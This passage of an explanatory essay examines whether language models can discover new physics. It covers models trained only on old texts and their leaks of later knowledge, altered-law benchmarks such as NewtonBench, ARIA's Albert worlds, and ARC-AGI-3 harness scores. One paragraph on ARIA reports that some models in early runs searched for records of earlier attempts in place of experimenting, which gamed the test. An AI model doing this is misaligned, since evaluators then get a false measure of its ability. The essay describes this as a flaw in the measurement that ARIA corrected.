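It may do, but the success is weak evidence. The line in question contains four arithmetic signs. Suppose a model copied the line, picked one sign at random and replaced it with one of the four other common signs. There are 16 such changes and only one of them is right, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

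1 − (15/16)^100 ≈ 99.8%

A model could therefore pass by making small random changes. The result would be more convincing if talkie answered correctly in most attempts, or solved a problem where the inverse looked nothing like the original.

These results resemble those of Han and colleagues, whose models were given the rules of an obscure programming language but couldn't use it to copy five characters. In both cases the prompt contained the new knowledge, but the models could do little beyond imitating the examples. However, talkie is far less capable than the models Han and colleagues tested, so its failure may have a different cause.

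Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. The project's list of models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes only versions with 13 billion weights, and *Time Machine Experiments*, from September 2026, still describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### How later knowledge gets in

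Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as "contamination-free by construction", but that is only true if every document is dated correctly. They used a program to look for words and phrases that were too modern, and it missed some. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed in the 1930s. The final version contained some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

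One way to check for leaks is to measure how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / (its length in bytes)

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this for descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for several old-text models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. A modern model's average surprise stayed fairly flat. This shows that the old-text models were trained on little text about later events, but a few stray documents would hardly change the average.

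Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The version of talkie trained for conversation could describe 53% of the events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, when answers didn't have to give the correct year. Since talkie failed to recall nearly half of the earlier events, it may also have failed to recall some later events that leaked into its training data. If it recalls leaked events as well as earlier ones, that data covers roughly 1.7% of the later events. This estimate is rough because some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

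GPT-1900 could describe only 14% of the earlier events, so it would reveal few leaks even if its training data contained many. A more capable model would be better at combining leaked facts, so leaks are a bigger problem for the kind of model that might pass Hassabis's test.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both happened because library records gave a whole series the date of its first volume, so a periodical that began before 1913 could pass the filter with all its later volumes.

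This kind of mistake is especially dangerous for a test on general relativity because many scientific journals are very old. The *Annalen der Physik*, where Einstein published a full account of the theory in 1916, dates back to the 1790s, so one misdated volume could contain the whole answer. Modern introductions and footnotes in reprints of old books can cause the same problem.

Teaching a model to answer questions creates more ways for modern influence to enter. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers. They report that talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but acknowledge that this also made it more modern. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the style of an online list.

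Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every word in a training answer, apart from common words such as "the", had to appear in the old passage the answer came from. They still used modern models to help write or select the training questions. Levine and colleagues hope that old-text models will eventually be good enough to judge one another. For mathematics, a program that checks proofs, like the one used in AlphaProof's training, could do the scoring without revealing any modern physics.

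### Why failure is hard to interpret

So far no model trained on old texts has discovered relativity, but all of them have been too weak for that failure to mean much. The table shows how often models chose the right answer in Luo and colleagues' tests. The last column is for a test where they had to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

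| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

On these tests, talkie is only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, an early language model with about an eighth as many weights, so there is little reason to expect talkie to discover new physics.

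Part of the difference comes from how the questions are written. Luo and colleagues took the everyday scenes, removed those that needed modern knowledge, and had a modern model rewrite many of the rest in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B's score then fell from 66% to 54%, while talkie's rose slightly, from 51% to 52%. So in language closer to its training texts, talkie did nearly as well as Qwen3-4B, a recent but much smaller model.

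*Chronologic* (2026) also found that results depend on the method of testing. When it measured the probability that models assigned to authentic answers from the past, talkie did best in every category, while modern models often gave a higher probability to answers that sounded modern. But when the models had to write the answers themselves, talkie scored only 20 to 23 for knowledge of the past, and two recent large models scored 94 and 98. A test that requires talkie to write answers, as a test on relativity would, could therefore underestimate what it has learned.

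Poor scans are another handicap, because the software that turns images of old pages into text often leaves it full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Errors probably do more harm in equations than in ordinary prose, since one wrong symbol can make an equation useless. A model meant to find Einstein's equations would need to have read many earlier equations.

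It would also need to read other languages. All these models learned mainly from English, but Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published their methods for curved spaces in French in 1900. A model trained only on English would miss much of what Einstein used. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind today's best, and the supply of old text is limited.

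Even a much better model might fail despite reasoning well. Thousands of capable physicists had the same knowledge in 1911, and nearly all of them would have failed too. A model might also arrive at something like Nordström's theory of gravity, which was reasonable before anyone had measured the bending of starlight, but the rules of the Einstein Test would count that as a failure.

Researchers could make failures easier to interpret by first checking that a model can use the physics it has read about. For example, they could ask it to predict how two balls will move after a collision, using numbers that appear nowhere in its training data. If it can't apply Newton's laws, its failure to improve on them doesn't show that language models in general can't do so.

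### What success would show

If a model trained only on text from before late 1907 found general relativity, and nobody could find later text in its training data, this would be very strong evidence against Zahavy's view that language models can't make such a jump. It would show that a system can find a new theory without having read it and without a body. The number of attempts would also matter, because if the model produced a million theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, much of the credit would belong to the physicist.

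Such a success would not show that a reasoner can do without background knowledge, because the model would have read about falling objects, ships, trains and clocks, along with Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Riemann's geometry. It would have started with far more knowledge of the world than the mind in the rust case, and would have read more than Einstein could have in several lifetimes. The knowledge-first side could reasonably count the result as support for its view, since the model would have rebuilt only a few years of physics from several centuries of writing.

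Old texts could still help test how much of that knowledge is necessary. Researchers could train one model on physics and mathematics from before 1907, and another on the same texts plus novels, newspapers, cookery books and sermons. If only the second found the equivalence principle, that would support the breadth hypothesis, provided the first had learned to read and reason equally well. That condition may be difficult to meet, because the physics texts alone might contain too little text for a model to learn language from, and adding ordinary prose would bring back the everyday knowledge the experiment was meant to leave out.

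## Tests in worlds with unfamiliar laws

Models trained only on old texts are weak, partly because there is so little old text. To test a modern language model without letting it recall the answers, researchers put it in a simulated world with different laws and let it experiment. Suppose iron in this world rusts only in dry air. A model that relies on real-world chemistry will predict that a gate will rust in the rain, and will be wrong until it tests a few nails in dry and damp jars.

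Tests in worlds with unfamiliar laws let the model choose its own experiments, usually up to a limit. Many of the facts it remembers from pretraining are useless or misleading in these worlds, so most of its success has to come from something other than recalling them.

### Altered laws of physics

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, took 12 well-known laws of physics and altered them by changing an operation or an exponent. This gave them 108 new laws, which were harder the more changes they contained. Gravity, for example, might follow

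F = G′m₁m₂ / r^1.5

instead of weakening with the square of the distance r. Doubling the distance then divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, whereas in our world it divides the force by 4. A model can find this out by keeping the masses fixed and measuring the force at two distances. A model that remembers Newton's law and skips the measurement will get it wrong.

Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model chooses the masses and the distance and sees the force. In the other two, the law is one step in a longer calculation. Zheng and colleagues give the model the other equations, but it sees only the end result. For instance, it might see how an object moved and have to work back to the force. An answer counts as correct if it has the right form, even if the constants are wrong.

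The table shows the percentage of laws that four models found without a tool for running code.

| Model | All tasks | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 92.4 | 29.9 |

(The paper's text gives GPT-5 75.9% overall and 40.3% on the hardest tasks, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

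The two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model and gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They should therefore know roughly the same physics, but R1 found about four times as many laws. So knowing physics isn't enough for this task, and practice in reasoning helps a great deal. However, R1 started from a pretrained model, so the comparison can't show what practice would achieve without pretraining.

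When Zheng and colleagues added a very small amount of random error to the measurements, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, one of the better models, fell by 12% to 16%. A tool for running code helped the weaker models but made several of the stronger ones slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used it to fit a formula that was nearly right and then stopped looking for a better one, though their only evidence is a correlation.

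In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at why a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed at these tasks. Its most common mistake was to make claims that its own data didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, the model identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

Yu and colleagues then wrote software that records every hypothesis, the results for and against it, and the questions still open, and makes the model check this record before it answers. With this software, Flash-Lite and two other models found up to 19.9% more NewtonBench laws than with the best rival method (for example, about 60 laws instead of 50). The software contains no physics, so at least some of the failures came from poor use of evidence.

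### How much it helps to remember the original law

An altered law still resembles the original. Someone who knows that gravity depends on two masses and a distance needs only to find the new exponent, so memory might help even in a changed world. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 118 problems from recent research papers.

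They first tested which published formulas 14 models remembered. They described a problem's variables to a model, showed it no data, and asked it five times for the published formula. They counted the formula as remembered if at least three answers had the right structure. There were 11 formulas that all 14 models remembered and 46 that none of them did.

Huang and colleagues then added something new to each formula and built a simulator that followed the altered version. For example, a formula for how earthquake shaking fades with distance might gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs. The models could query the simulator a limited number of times.

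| | Formulas all models remembered | Formulas no model remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Runs that recovered the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Remembering a formula helped models find the published part of a law but apparently not the new part. In one problem, about how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the textbook formula and none found the altered one. Claude Opus 5.5 remembered the most formulas, but GPT-6 was clearly the best at recovering altered laws. It found the whole law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose formulas no model remembered.

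These results support one part of the reasoning-first view, that remembering a particular law contributes little to finding how it has been changed. But the remembered formulas may also have been the ones whose changes were hardest for the models to detect. And a model that can't reproduce an earthquake formula may still have learned a lot in pretraining about how waves lose energy.

Both tests make the task easier by telling the model what to measure. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that in NewtonBench the model already knows the relevant variables. BACON had the same help with Kepler's law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) raises a similar criticism and offers stranger worlds, including some with invisible particles, extra dimensions, or forces whose strength changes over time. There, the model may have to suspect that something exists before it can measure it. Yu and colleagues' software helped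 here too, reducing the error in predicted movements by up to 94%.

### Albert's five worlds

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, went further and invented whole sets of rules to test whether a model could discover rules unlike any it had seen, or only variations on familiar ones. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes its system, Albert, a program built by Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha that organises a language model into a small research team.

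In the team described in ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), an Explorer makes some first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some safer than others, with an experiment for each. A Director picks one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. When the record of results gets too long, a Chronicler summarises it. The cycle repeats until the Director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

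ARIA put Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments. Each instrument measured things, changed things, or did both. ARIA says experiments in these worlds behaved completely differently from the same experiments on Earth. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run.

| World | Rules GPT-5.5 found | Rules Gemini 3.5 Flash found |
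|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

No model found all the rules in ecology, genetics or physics, but scores had risen sharply over about six months. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found five rules by experiment, which is hard to explain as recall if the rules were as strange as ARIA describes.

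The scoring was generous, though. A model with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in a run will find two per run on average, but its best run out of three will average about 2.9. ARIA also didn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would get full marks, even though it would often predict the next experiment wrongly. On the other hand, partly correct rules earned nothing. Gemini and GPT models did the marking, and people checked many of their decisions.

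ARIA has kept the worlds unpublished so that they don't end up in the training data of future models. As a result, outsiders can't check how unfamiliar the rules were. A rule in the ecology world, for example, might be an ordinary relationship between predators and prey with the names changed. ARIA also worries that worlds designed with the help of language models may suit language models.

Early runs of ARIA also had a new kind of contamination, in which some models looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA now keeps each run separate. It notes that reading old records is reasonable for a researcher, and is a problem here only because the test is meant to measure discovery.

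### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the coloured puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, gives the player even less information than Albert's worlds, where the models were at least told what their instruments were for. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as pressing an arrow or clicking on a square. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do, or how to finish a level. Later levels keep the same basic rules and add new ones.

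*VISTA* (2026) explains that a model gets full credit for a level if it finishes it in as many actions as people needed on their first attempt, less if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. A model that tries everything at random will therefore score badly even if it eventually wins.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, set the standard by testing about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean that every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making the human score look low, but a figure well below 100% is plausible because the standard excludes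 everyone who gave up.

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to a revised version of its paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these figures come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

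The same page gives Astra 99.9%, but on a different harness. OpenAI says the Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its recent moves and the notes it chose to write, but the harness drops the oldest moves once the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The table shows Astra's scores at several settings for how much it thinks before acting.

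| Amount of thinking | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore measures the value of a better memory, since the model was the same. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different tests, and that TNW's own earlier coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. A better memory had also helped Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own experiment on the public games.

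With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, so it didn't need more experience of a new world than people do. In the Standard harness, it had to decide what was worth writing down, and it invented a compact shorthand for objects, positions and plans. Byrnes doubted that models could build much on their own notes when the ideas were new. Astra did so in these games, but a game has only a few rules, while a new science has a very large number of connected ideas.

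Astra also built world models in the predictive sense. In a third harness that let it write code, it played a maze game with moving guards. It wrote one program to predict where the guards would go and another to compare predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize says that solving these games doesn't show that Astra has general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one experiment can settle a question that would take dozens of trials in a real laboratory. The games also require only core knowledge, such as the existence of separate objects, so a player has little use for broad knowledge of the world. Outsiders also can't tell how much Astra had practised on similar games.

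### Old knowledge that hides new physics

None of these tests compared a pretrained model with one that had no pretraining. A cosmology study did, although it used a much more specialised neural network. Veena Krishnaraj, Adrian Bayer and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics*, and ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old* (2026) describes it.

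Krishnaraj and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the physics of a simulated universe from how its matter is distributed. Cosmologists have many simulations based on their standard model, ΛCDM. They suspect that the model is incomplete, but simulating the alternatives takes much more computation. The researchers therefore trained the network first on ΛCDM simulations and then on a smaller number of simulations of alternative models. In some cases, this cut the number of alternative simulations needed by more than a factor of ten.

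The mathematics of induction predicts this kind of saving, in which background knowledge replaces a large amount of data. Pretraining wasn't strictly necessary for this task, because a network without it could do as well if it were trained on ten times as many compute-intensive simulations.

Early training interfered with learning one kind of new physics, the effect of massive neutrinos. Neutrinos, very light particles that pass through almost everything, make matter clump slightly less on small scales if they have mass. A standard universe with a lower value of σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps, looks much the same. The pretrained network had learned to attribute such patterns to σ₈, and still did so when neutrinos caused them. Krishnaraj and colleagues call this *negative transfer*. The confusion disappeared when they removed the small-scale patterns that the two explanations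 share.

The chemists who believed in phlogiston had a similar problem. But the harm to the network depended on the resemblance, since the network easily learned other kinds of new physics that left more distinctive patterns. The harm also depended on the network's design, and the best network had parts left unused in early training that it could later use for the new physics.

Some of the language models' failures may have a similar cause. A model that misses an altered law of gravity may reason poorly, or it may rely too much on the law it learned in pretraining. A control with ordinary physics would help distinguish these explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one, a simulated room where balls fall and collide as usual, alongside 14 rooms that each change one law. If a model does well in the ordinary room and badly in the others,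 its knowledge is probably misleading it in the altered rooms or letting it succeed in the ordinary room without working out the laws.

### What the models brought with them

Language models can now build working models of small worlds whose laws they have never read about, even when some of what they have read is wrong. This is strong evidence that they do more than recall facts, but much weaker evidence that a reasoner could build such models without pretraining, because the language models also learned from text how to experiment.

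To find the exponent 1.5 in the altered law of gravity, a model can keep the masses fixed, double the distance to simplify the arithmetic, look for a short formula, and use algebra to write it. Physics textbooks, laboratory manuals and school exercises demonstrate all of these steps many times. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on this kind of procedural knowledge when they solve mathematical problems, and it remains available in the altered worlds.

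People also built some of the scientific method into the tests. Albert's designers told it to observe, propose several hypotheses, choose one and test it. Yu and colleagues wrote software to make a model weigh its evidence. NewtonBench supplies the variables. A mind without pretraining would have to discover for itself, as people once did, that it helps to change one thing at a time.

The worlds also resemble ours more than they appear to, because their laws are stable and a few quantities usually determine what happens. Someone who grew up on Earth would take this for granted, unlike a learner with no background knowledge. If the laws changed whenever anyone measured them, nearly all the methods that the models had learned would fail, and so would the methods people use.

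Researchers could test whether a reasoner that has the methods also needs the facts by training a model on algebra, logic and invented experiments, without any real physics or everyday life, and then putting it in the same worlds. They could start with the language model that Han, Lee and colleagues first trained on cellular automata, leaving out its later training on ordinary text. If such a model found the altered law of gravity in as few experiments as GPT-5, broad knowledge of the real world would be unnecessary for that task. The model would still have learned its methods from examples people designed. To remove those too, the researchers would have to start with random weights and reward the model only for predicting what happens next in the simulated world.
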